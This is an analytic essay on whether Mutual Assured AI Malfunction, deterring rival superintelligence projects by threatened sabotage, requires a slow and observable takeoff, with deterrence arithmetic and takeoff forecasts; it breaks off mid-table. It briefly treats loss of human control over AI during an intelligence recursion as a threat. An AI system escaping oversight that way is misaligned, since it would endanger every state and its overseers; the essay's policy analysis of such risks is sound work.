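# Does deterring rival AI projects by threat of sabotage depend on a slow and observable takeoff?

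## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed condition in which states avoid seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it in *Superintelligence Strategy* after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The other parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to build national strength.

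The proposal aims to deter rival attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

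Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, expect a fast takeoff. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and they cite the board game Go as a precedent. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most science and nearly all strategy lack, so the precedent is suggestive at best. But it does illustrate how a fast takeoff would look to a government watching from outside.

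### The argument step by step

The proposal starts from what would happen to other states if one state alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, list weapons that a state with superhuman scientists and engineers might develop, such as better defences against ballistic missiles, new kinds of drones, and far-reaching cyberweapons. They put more weight on the pace of development than on any single weapon. If a state makes breakthroughs much faster than its rivals, it can keep fielding them first until it holds a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist it.

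In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay with Oscar Delaney, Wildeford doubts that anyone would get that far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could do so through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation designs the next. AI that merely helps human researchers does not count. Once a state can run its research at machine speed, they argue, a lead of a few months could turn into one that nobody can close. Their case depends heavily on this answer, because without a recursion, or something equally abrupt, a small lead may well stay small, and rivals have less reason to consider an attack.

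A state that builds superintelligence might also lose control of it, most plausibly during a recursion, when humans would oversee very little of what the machines were designing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the builder can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control, and endangers every state, including itself, if it doesn't. Rivals therefore face a threat either way and need not work out which will happen. Even the builder's allies, who might not mind a friendly monopoly, have reason to worry about it losing control.

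Hendrycks and Khoja think that a promise by the builder of a superintelligence to use it only for peaceful purposes would be worthless. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States, because nothing could hold the Americans to it once they had superintelligence. If rivals cannot rely on promises and waiting means submission, they will try to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals also have the means to do so, because laboratories guard their secrets poorly and large data centers are exposed targets.

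The last step of the argument is that a government has little reason to spend a fortune on a project it expects rivals to wreck. If every capable government reasons this way, none makes the attempt and no sabotage has to take place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

The last step, that a government would give up its project under threat of sabotage, seems the least secure. The earlier steps establish, at most, that rivals would want to sabotage a bid for superintelligence. A government that foresees this could give up, but it could also hide the project, fortify it or hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would press on at all costs against a robust response. They also argue that if one did, the threat would still force it to divert resources from research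 to protection, and its rivals would learn of its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Those effects would be useful, but they would not amount to deterrence, and a state that is slowed down may still build superintelligence.

### The escalation ladder

The proposal relies heavily on the steps between doing nothing and bombing a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options as an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage, which tells a government what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage of the rival's AI development, followed by overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and then physical strikes on data centers. At the top are wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. A maiming attack is any act on this ladder, cyber or physical, that is meant to disable or set back a rival's AI project, so espionage alone does not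 qualify.

The escalation ladder is a Cold War idea. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, recounts that strategists first saw escalation as tragic, because any serious fighting between the superpowers, however limited at first, would soon run out of control and become total war. In the 1960s strategists developed a more hopeful version, in which a war might grow in stages and a state that was dominant at one stage could leave its adversary with the unpleasant choice of whether to move to the next. MAIM relies on the hopeful version, since early, mild interference is supposed to show a rival that it has gone too far while there is still room to back down.

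Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are not advocating attacks, and they treat strikes on data centers as a last resort that states will probably not need. *Against racing to AGI* warns, however, that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### A default condition and its upkeep

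Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is the default, whereas most deterrence schemes have to be adopted by governments. They argue that states can already spy on one another's AI projects and interfere with them, so a form of deterrence arises without a treaty as soon as governments understand their position. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands need little reason to prepare, because their job is to spy on rivals' technology and plan how to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI futures, is more guarded and says only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default".

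It matters what exactly is supposed to come by default. That states will *want* to sabotage a threatening project, and will prepare to, is a fairly modest forecast. That their preparations will add up to stable restraint is a much larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect concede the difference when they describe the default as "unstructured preemption" and present MAIM's measures as the way to turn it into something steadier. On this later account restraint takes work, and the two texts together recommend quite a lot of it:

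- Governments should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war.
- They should discuss red lines, a red line being a development that a state declares or hints would trigger its response, and revise them as the technology changes. An intelligence recursion is the main candidate. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss "AGI" as too empty a term to serve.
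- They should improve their means of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that leaders have less cause to consider missiles.
- They should put large data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to widen into a general conflict.
- They should refrain from drastic hardening, which means protecting a project from attack by burying, guarding, dispersing or duplicating it.
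- They should open AI projects to outside scrutiny, eventually including inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

The proposal requires a government to leave what may be its most valuable national project open to attack and to let its rivals watch it, which is a strange thing to ask. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the alternative, an opaque and heavily fortified race, would be worse for everyone, and that the threat of sabotage would itself persuade wary states to accept scrutiny.

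The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that states might eventually go ahead with a recursion, slowly, under the supervision of several countries and with an agreement to share the benefits. MAIM can therefore be judged by a lower standard than a permanent peace, but it still has to work during the years when AI is advancing fastest.

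### Denial, punishment and prevention

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an unwanted act. Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when an army stands in the path of an invader. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as sanctions or nuclear retaliation. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since its central threat is that the project will not succeed. The wider hostilities at the top of its escalation ladder add a threat of punishment.

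A little arithmetic brings out the difference. Suppose that success would be worth *V* to a state, that the project costs *c*, that sabotage stops it with probability *s*, and that the state then suffers a further penalty *P*. It goes ahead if

(1 − *s*)*V* > *c* + *sP*.

Denial works by raising *s* and punishment by raising *P*. Suppose the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of the project. Without a penalty, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to make the project not worthwhile. With a penalty as large as the prize, about 50 percent is enough. If fear of losing control cuts the value of the prize to ten times the cost, sabotage without a penalty has to succeed 90 percent of the time.

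Real leaders do not calculate like this, and sabotage often delays a project without ending it. But the pattern still poses a difficulty for MAIM. The more superintelligence would be worth to its owner, the more reason rivals have to fear it, and the more reliable their sabotage must be to deter the project by denial.

Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable than punishment. One reason is that an army in an invader's path is easy to see and hard to doubt. A threat of covert sabotage is harder to see and easier to doubt, because revealing the methods would help the rival block them. Mazarr also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which is forcing an actor to do something. A demand that a rival shut down research already under way looks more like compellence. This may be one reason to draw the line at a recursion, which a rival can be told not to begin.

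The terms "preventive" and "preemptive" have also caused some confusion. A preemptive attack forestalls an attack that the other side seems about to launch, while a preventive attack forestalls a future shift of power. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage preventive, but Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption. The choice affects how the threat looks to others, because a preemptive attack has a far better claim to be self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja openly make that claim, arguing that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so sabotage is a proportionate response. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had called such threats "unilateral and coercive".

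"Preventive" is the better word, given the ordinary meanings of the terms. A finished superintelligence would shift power enormously, but a state building one has not yet decided to attack anybody and may never do so. Mazarr takes the same view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of "preventative war".

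### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

The name resembles mutual assured destruction, but the comparison fits only partly. Freedman recounts that in the 1950s, RAND analysts showed that a well-designed first strike might destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could use them. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which missile-carrying submarines eventually provided. The threat of retaliation deterred both sides from using weapons they already had, and neither side had to stop the other from building them.

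Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before a rival's dangerous capability exists. Critics have objected that MAIM lacks features on which nuclear deterrence relied, such as assured retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong tests. They argue that a state would disrupt a project because it saw the project as a threat, and that the prospect of disruption can discourage the project regardless of who would carry it out. They suggest that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. This answer is fair as far as it goes, but it gives up much of the reassurance that MAIM's name borrows from nuclear deterrence. The record of mutual assured destruction concerns threats of retaliation, so it proves little about threats to stop a rival from building something.

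MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. Submarines stabilized the nuclear balance because an enemy could not find and destroy them, but MAIM would fail if a state built an AI project that its rivals could not find or destroy.

Nuclear retaliation and sabotage differ even more in their timing. A submarine crew can retaliate a day or a week after an attack, and the threat deters almost as well despite the delay. Sabotage that comes a week after a rival has secured a decisive advantage may be useless. Freedman describes this kind of failure in general terms. A state knows that its adversary needs deterring but does not realise what the adversary is doing until too late, and by then "deterrence has become irrelevant".

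MAIM therefore needs a detection window, the time between the first usable sign of a dangerous project and the last point at which sabotage can prevent its result. The window has to be long enough for a government to notice the sign, understand it and act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. The prospect of a sudden leap through recursion would make a rival's project frightening enough to attack, but a more sudden leap would also leave less time to detect the project and sabotage it.

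## What must be true for a threat of sabotage to deter

A long enough detection window is only one of the things that deterrence needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a fuller list in April 2025, when it tested the proposal against the general theory of deterrence. It started from Michael Mazarr's work. His *Understanding Deterrence* (2020) examines three conditions for success: how strongly the aggressor is motivated, how clear it is what the defender forbids and how it will respond, and whether the defender has the capability and the will to carry out its threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) turns this framework into a checklist of seven conditions. Applied to AI, they are:

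1. A state cannot build a threatening AI without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. The state believes that its rivals are able to carry out their threat.
5. It believes that they are willing to, despite what an attack would cost them.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state stands to gain.
7. The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits at all.

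MIRI illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. The first two conditions are easy to meet because China cannot invade without launching an attack, and an invasion fleet is hard to miss. By contrast, MIRI thinks the main flaw in MAIM is that it lacks a clear red line that rivals can monitor. MIRI also doubts the fourth condition, because it expects sabotage to delay a project, not end it.

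MIRI also finds a circular dependency in the second condition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state can hardly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it cannot monitor, and monitoring the line would require inspections. The state could threaten other assets until the rival admits inspectors, but MIRI thinks this has no precedent and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a gradual move to verification, which would avoid this problem if espionage gave at least a partial view, because a state could then make a limited threat and bargain from there. If spies saw almost nothing, MIRI's objection would stand.

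The seventh condition is the hardest to judge. MIRI accepts that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even where the odds favoured a bid. But fear of a rival's superintelligence could equally make them reckless. Governments might also let private companies continue because intervening could spoil their own chance of winning.

### Timing

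The checklist has no separate condition for time, although MIRI does worry that a recursion would demand an unattainable speed of response. The condition is simple to write down. Sabotage can come soon enough only if

detection lag + decision time + execution time < detection window.

The detection lag runs from the first usable sign of a dangerous project until a rival government recognises the danger. Decision time runs from then until the government orders an attack, and execution time runs from the order until the attack takes effect. Suppose the detection lag is three months and the other two stages take one month each, for a total of five months. These figures are invented to illustrate the condition.

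| Detection window | Result with a five-month response | Detection lag that would still be short enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months to spare | under 10 months |
| 3 months | 2 months too late | under 1 month |
| 2 weeks | about 4½ months too late | none |

Deciding on sabotage and carrying it out takes two months. If the window for sabotage is three months, better intelligence would solve the problem by letting the government spot the project within the first month. If the window is two weeks, the government would be too late even if it spotted the project on the first day. Deterrence can therefore fail because a takeoff is too fast, even if it is perfectly observable, or because a slow takeoff goes unnoticed.

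Governments can respond faster if they prepare the sabotage and agree on what would trigger it in advance. The response might then take days. But leaders would have less time to find out that an alarm was false, and a government committed to acting within days will probably act on worse evidence.

The escalation ladder adds further delay because each warning takes time to work. Suppose a government carries out its first act of sabotage in month five, waits a month to see whether its rival backs down, and then needs two more months to decide on the next step and carry it out. At that pace, the next three acts come in months eight, eleven and fourteen, so a year-long window leaves room for three acts in total and a six-month window for only one. In the shorter window, the government would have to choose between a mild attack that may not suffice and a severe one without warning.

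The threatened state also has some influence over how long the window lasts. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack will be able to stop them. A threat of sabotage may therefore encourage a state to hurry, particularly if it thinks it is already close.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Wildeford's co-author, Delaney, observes that a takeoff can be too slow for MAIM as well as too fast, because rivals have nothing to prevent if no project is likely to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave time to respond, though this depends on disputed estimates of the window.

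### The value of holding back

Sabotage that comes in time must also make a bid for superintelligence unattractive. A comparison between the prize and the cost of the project leaves out something important, namely what a state has if it holds back. Let winning be worth 1 to a state, let restraint be worth *r*, and let *s* be what the state is left with if it makes a bid and its rivals stop it. (The letter *s* stands here for a payoff, not a probability.) If *p* is the chance that they stop it, a bid is worth (1 − *p*) + *ps* on average. Restraint is worth more only if

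*p* > (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*).

This too is an illustration, and nobody can measure *r* or *s*. If restraint is worth 0.5 and a failed bid leaves the state with nothing, rivals need a better than 50 percent chance of stopping the bid to deter the state. If a failed bid leaves the state with 0.4, they need more than 83 percent. As *s* approaches *r*, the required chance approaches certainty, because failing leaves the state almost as well off as restraint would.

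This difficulty underlies a well-known objection to MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a credible threat might not deter, because halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. In the notation above, *s* is about equal to *r*, so the threat adds no reason to stop.

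The objection holds for some threats but is too strong for others. A state that refrains from a recursion can keep its data centers and its ordinary AI industry. It would lose both if an attack destroyed the data centers, so *s* would lie well below *r*. The objection is strongest where rivals demand that a state shut down its whole programme, or where the sabotage would ruin a training run and little else.

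Mild sabotage is also the kind that rivals would most readily carry out, which makes it a believable threat, but it leaves a failed bidder nearly as well off as one that never tried. The higher steps of MAIM's escalation ladder would hurt much more, but a government might not dare to take them. MIRI similarly argues that delay alone is too weak a threat against a state that hopes for world dominance, and that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, with a greater danger of escalation.

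By the same inequality, raising the value of restraint also makes deterrence easier, and this requires no sabotage. If *s* stays at 0.4 and the value of restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the required chance of stopping a bid falls from 83 percent to 33 percent. Restraint is worth more to a state if its rivals hold back too and if it can expect a share of the benefits when development resumes. MIRI suggests further research on combining threats with such inducements. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also be willing to limit its own, and that most American objectives could survive an outcome in which both countries remained great powers.

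Restraint can also be worth very little. A government that expects its rival to go ahead secretly and then dominate it might put *r* at 0.1. To deter it, its rivals would need a better than 90 percent chance of stopping its bid, even if a failed bid would leave it with nothing. MIRI doubts that either the United States or China would be content with possible inferiority, which suggests a low *r* on both sides. A state that cannot check whether its rival is holding back has less reason to hold back itself, so the value of restraint depends on how well each side can observe the other.

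Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage can influence even a state that continues its AI project. The threats make it spend resources on protection, and they can also steer it towards safer methods if rivals reserve the most severe sabotage for the most dangerous ones, such as recursive self-improvement.

A threat that fails to deter a state from making a bid could still move it to a slower project. Suppose restraint is worth 0.5 to the state, a failed bid 0.4, a successful recursion 1, and a successful slower project under human supervision 0.8. If rivals have a 20 percent chance of stopping either project, the recursion is worth 0.88 on average and the slower project 0.72, so the state chooses the recursion. If rivals concentrate on recursions and raise their chance of stopping one to 70 percent, its average value falls to 0.58. Both projects are still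 worth more than restraint, so the state still makes a bid, but it does better with the slower project, which is still worth 0.72.

This is a benefit, and a slower project would also give rivals more time to detect it. But the benefit depends on rivals being able to tell the two projects apart. If they cannot, the state has no reason to prefer the safer method and may prefer whichever is easier to hide.

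### The chance of stopping a bid

The chance *p* has several parts. Rivals must see the project in time, decide to act, and succeed in disabling it. If each of these has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have gone well, then

*p* = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Three fairly strong capabilities thus give only about a 50 percent chance of stopping a project. That is barely enough to deter a state if a failed bid would leave it with nothing, and far too little if the threshold is 0.83, which would require each probability to be about 0.94. *p* also can't be higher than the lowest of the three probabilities. A government with a 40 percent chance of noticing a project in time has at most a 40 percent chance of stopping it, however good its cyberweapons are. Deterrence also depends on how likely the threatened state thinks it is to be stopped, and covert threats are easy to doubt.

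Delaney multiplies broader conditions in the same way. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. Each later figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the multiplication does not require the premises to be independent, though Delaney describes them as largely so.

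The figures are one researcher's judgement, and they do not measure the chance that MAIM deters, because Delaney's second premise requires attacks to take place. If the United States expected attacks and therefore never made a bid, the threat would have worked but the premise would be false. Delaney recognises that an American government that expected to back down might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

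More rivals could make a bid much riskier. MIRI's analysis covers only the United States and China, but Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If each rival independently had a 51 percent chance of stopping a project, two would have a 76 percent chance between them and three an 88 percent chance. Three such rivals would together pass the 83 percent threshold, though one alone would fall well short of it.

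But rivals' chances of stopping a project are unlikely to be independent. A project that is well hidden from one intelligence service is probably well hidden from the others. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that all the rivals see the project, and otherwise none does, while their decisions and their success in disabling it remain independent. Three rivals then have a 76 percent chance of stopping it, and adding more rivals cannot raise the chance above 80 percent. If a project that withstands one rival's attack would also withstand the others', the maximum falls to 64 percent.

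A laboratory that improved its security could lower two parts of *p*, the chance of detection and the chance that sabotage succeeds, for every rival at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a standoff of this kind largely requires security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage one another's projects. Rivals may also wait for one another to act, since all of them would benefit from an attack but the attacker would bear most of the risk.

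### The promise of restraint

A threat deters a state only if the state can avoid the attack by holding back. If it expects the same treatment whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the economist Roger Myerson, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, makes this point about deterrence in general. He writes that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the chance that the defender carries it out after a provocation minus the chance that the defender carries it out without one.

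For AI, the second chance is largely the chance of a false alarm. Call it *q*, and suppose that an attack leaves an innocent state with the same *s* as a guilty one. The payoff condition becomes

*p* > [(1 − *r*) + *q*(*r* − *s*)]/(1 − *s*).

With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0, *p* must be above 0.5 if rivals never attack by mistake. It must be above 0.6 if they have a 20 percent chance of attacking a state that is holding back, and above 0.75 if that chance is 50 percent. If *q* is as high as *p*, no threat is enough. The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of rivals. If three governments each have an independent 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake, a state that is holding back has about a 14 percent chance of being attacked at least once.

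Mistakes are only part of the problem. Myerson argues that a state will not accept a red line if it expects the other side to respond by moving the line forward and demanding more, and that it may decide to fight now instead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to revise red lines as the technology changes. This is sensible given how quickly AI develops, but it makes a lasting promise of restraint harder to believe. China might reasonably ask whether an American red line at recursion would stay there once China accepted it.

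Myerson thinks weaker countries have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while stronger ones have more trouble convincing them of their restraint. If so, the United States could easily persuade a rival that it could attack, but would have more trouble persuading the rival that good behaviour would keep it safe. Myerson suggests that neutral observers can help by publicly judging whether a country has kept its threats and promises. These observers would have little evidence if both the AI project and the sabotage were secret.

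### Observability in a model of arms programmes

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study how observability affects threats of preventive war. Scholars had generally thought that a large, rapid shift of power, produced by economic growth, was enough to cause such a war. Debs and Monteiro object that most large, rapid shifts result from military investments that a state chooses to make. Their formal model therefore treats the shift as a choice, which a threat can influence in a way that it cannot influence an economic trend.

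In the model, there is no war if a state's adversary can perfectly observe its decision to invest in arms. The state knows that arming would provoke a preventive war before it could benefit, so it does not arm, and its adversary has no reason to attack. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to arm in secret before its adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

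The payoff condition helps explain why secrecy is so damaging to deterrence. If transparency is perfect and attacks always succeed, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and the threat deters any state that would rather hold back than lose its project. Secrecy lowers *p* because some projects escape notice. If rivals respond by attacking on suspicion, they also raise *q*. If a state has *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0, rivals with a 60 percent chance of stopping a real bid deter it as long as they never attack by mistake. But if their suspicion gives an innocent state a 30 percent chance of being attacked, they need a 65 percent chance of stopping a real bid, so they no longer deter it.

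This is probably the most favourable result for MAIM in the theory of preventive war, because it shows that a threat to attack can keep the peace without anyone carrying it out. But AI fits its assumptions imperfectly. Private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI, and they improve their systems for commercial reasons whether or not the government wants a decisive advantage. Part of any shift of power would then resemble economic growth more than a military investment. A recursion fits the model better, because someone has to decide to hand AI research over to machines, but outsiders would have to observe that decision and not just the computers running the research.

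The peaceful result also assumes that an adversary can still fight an effective preventive war once it learns of the investment. An arms programme that takes years to produce weapons normally leaves enough time for this, but a two-week takeoff would not, even if every rival learned of the decision to invest on the day it was made.

There are grounds for thinking that secrecy would seldom lead to an actual attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another formal study, finds that models predict too much war when they assume that states can foresee shifts of power. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. A low risk of attack is good for peace, but it weakens MAIM. If uncertain governments usually hesitate to attack, a state that can keep its rivals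 uncertain has less to fear from their threats.

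## How much time a fast takeoff would leave

An intelligence recursion could shorten the detection window because it would replace human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, with AI labour that grows very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million human researchers. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The AI researchers would also improve over time, since each generation's discoveries would go into building the next.

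*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort starts to grow at many times its old rate. The estimate leaves out improvements in each AI researcher's ability, so it may be too low. But if a million researchers produce a tenfold speedup, they are wasting nearly all of their effort, and the length of a takeoff depends heavily on how much they waste.

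### What could slow a recursion

Computing power is probably the most important limit. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superintelligence, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) guess at the effect of this limit. Their fictional AI company has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its progress in algorithms is only four times faster. Six months later, the company has 300,000 AI researchers, each better than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast, and its progress is 50 times faster.

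Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, and AI researchers cannot build chip factories quickly. In the scenario, making algorithmic progress ten times faster therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

Experiments and training also take time, however clever the researchers are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasting model to allow for the time it takes to retrain AI systems with newly discovered algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

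Ideas also become harder to find. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten years, the AI researchers would reach them after 18 to 37 days. A recursion can therefore be extremely fast and still stop short of superintelligence.

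Whether it speeds up or fades depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. This shows in how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes two months:

- If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, six doublings take about six months. Any number of further doublings would fit into less than one more month, until some physical limit stopped them.
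- If every doubling takes two months, six take a year.
- If each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, six take about 20 months.

The two months are a made-up figure, but the ratios are based on published forecasts. The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a ratio of about 0.7. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has a median ratio of 1.2 if research speeds up only through better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38 percent of its simulations the doublings still get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. Growing supplies of chips would make the takeoff somewhat faster than these ratios imply. Still, the group moved from the first of these cases to the third within a year, mostly by changing how it modelled the problem, and nobody has yet observed a recursion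 that could show which ratio is right.

### Estimates of the length of a takeoff

The oldest and most extreme of the well-known estimates comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called a takeoff fast if AI went from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. He defined these as categories and judged their likelihood from general principles, at a time when no AI did its own research. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense would almost certainly rule out MAIM unless rivals acted before it began.

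Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at "months to years", which they think gives rivals plenty of time. They contrast this with "days to weeks", a range they attribute to David Abecassis of MIRI. The MIRI essay they are answering gives no such range. MIRI reports only that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. That could describe a recursion lasting three or four months if rivals were slow to notice it. "Months to years" also doesn't guarantee plenty of time, since two months would be too short for the five-month response in the earlier illustration.

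In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the full automation of coding and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated this by dividing the takeoff into milestones, guessing how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next, and shortening that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario, so a year of it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

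The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a longer median takeoff than the model behind the scenario, but it still gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results by judgement. He raised the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year from 26 to 30 percent, and in under three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model ignores the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff begins, and expected little evidence about takeoff speed within the following year.

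An earlier model by Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden looked mainly at how quickly the computing power AI systems need for the same work had fallen, according to the AI Futures Project. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software explosion, which runs on existing chips, from slower-starting ones in which AI also improves chip technology and eventually produces the chips. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, whereas one that includes chip production would spread it across many countries and industries. A software explosion is therefore the hardest case for MAIM, since it would probably be the fastest to start and the most likely to give one state a decisive advantage.

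These estimates do not justify confidence either that a takeoff would last only a few days or that it would leave rivals ample time to respond. Even forecasters who now expect a slower takeoff give substantial probability to one of less than a year. The 2026 forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Regulation or successful sabotage would lengthen the takeoff, so the forecasts describe the speed rivals would face if they did nothing.

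### How far automation had gone by 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was still helping human researchers, not replacing them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares widely varying estimates of how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believed this was too low, because people who found AI useful had been less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff put their own speedup at 4 times on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Kokotajlo settled on about 2 times.

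These differences greatly change the estimate of when a recursion might begin. Kokotajlo estimated that the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus one, was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. At that rate, full automation would take about 21 months from a speedup of 2 times, 13 months from the 4 times in the Anthropic survey, and about 44 months from METR's lowest figure.

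Coding is also only part of research. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in the update, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI is gaining that skill alongside coding ability, automated research could soon follow automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged overall that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. If progress stayed at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, the nine months from automated coding to superintelligence would become twelve.

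### *AI 2027* as a worked case

The scenario follows an American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they made up the events, so the scenario is not evidence that anything similar would happen. It is useful because it puts dates on matters that debates over MAIM usually leave vague. The table gives the dates in the ending where OpenBrain races ahead.

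| Date in 2027 | Development at OpenBrain | Months before superintelligence | What governments know |
|---|---|---|---|
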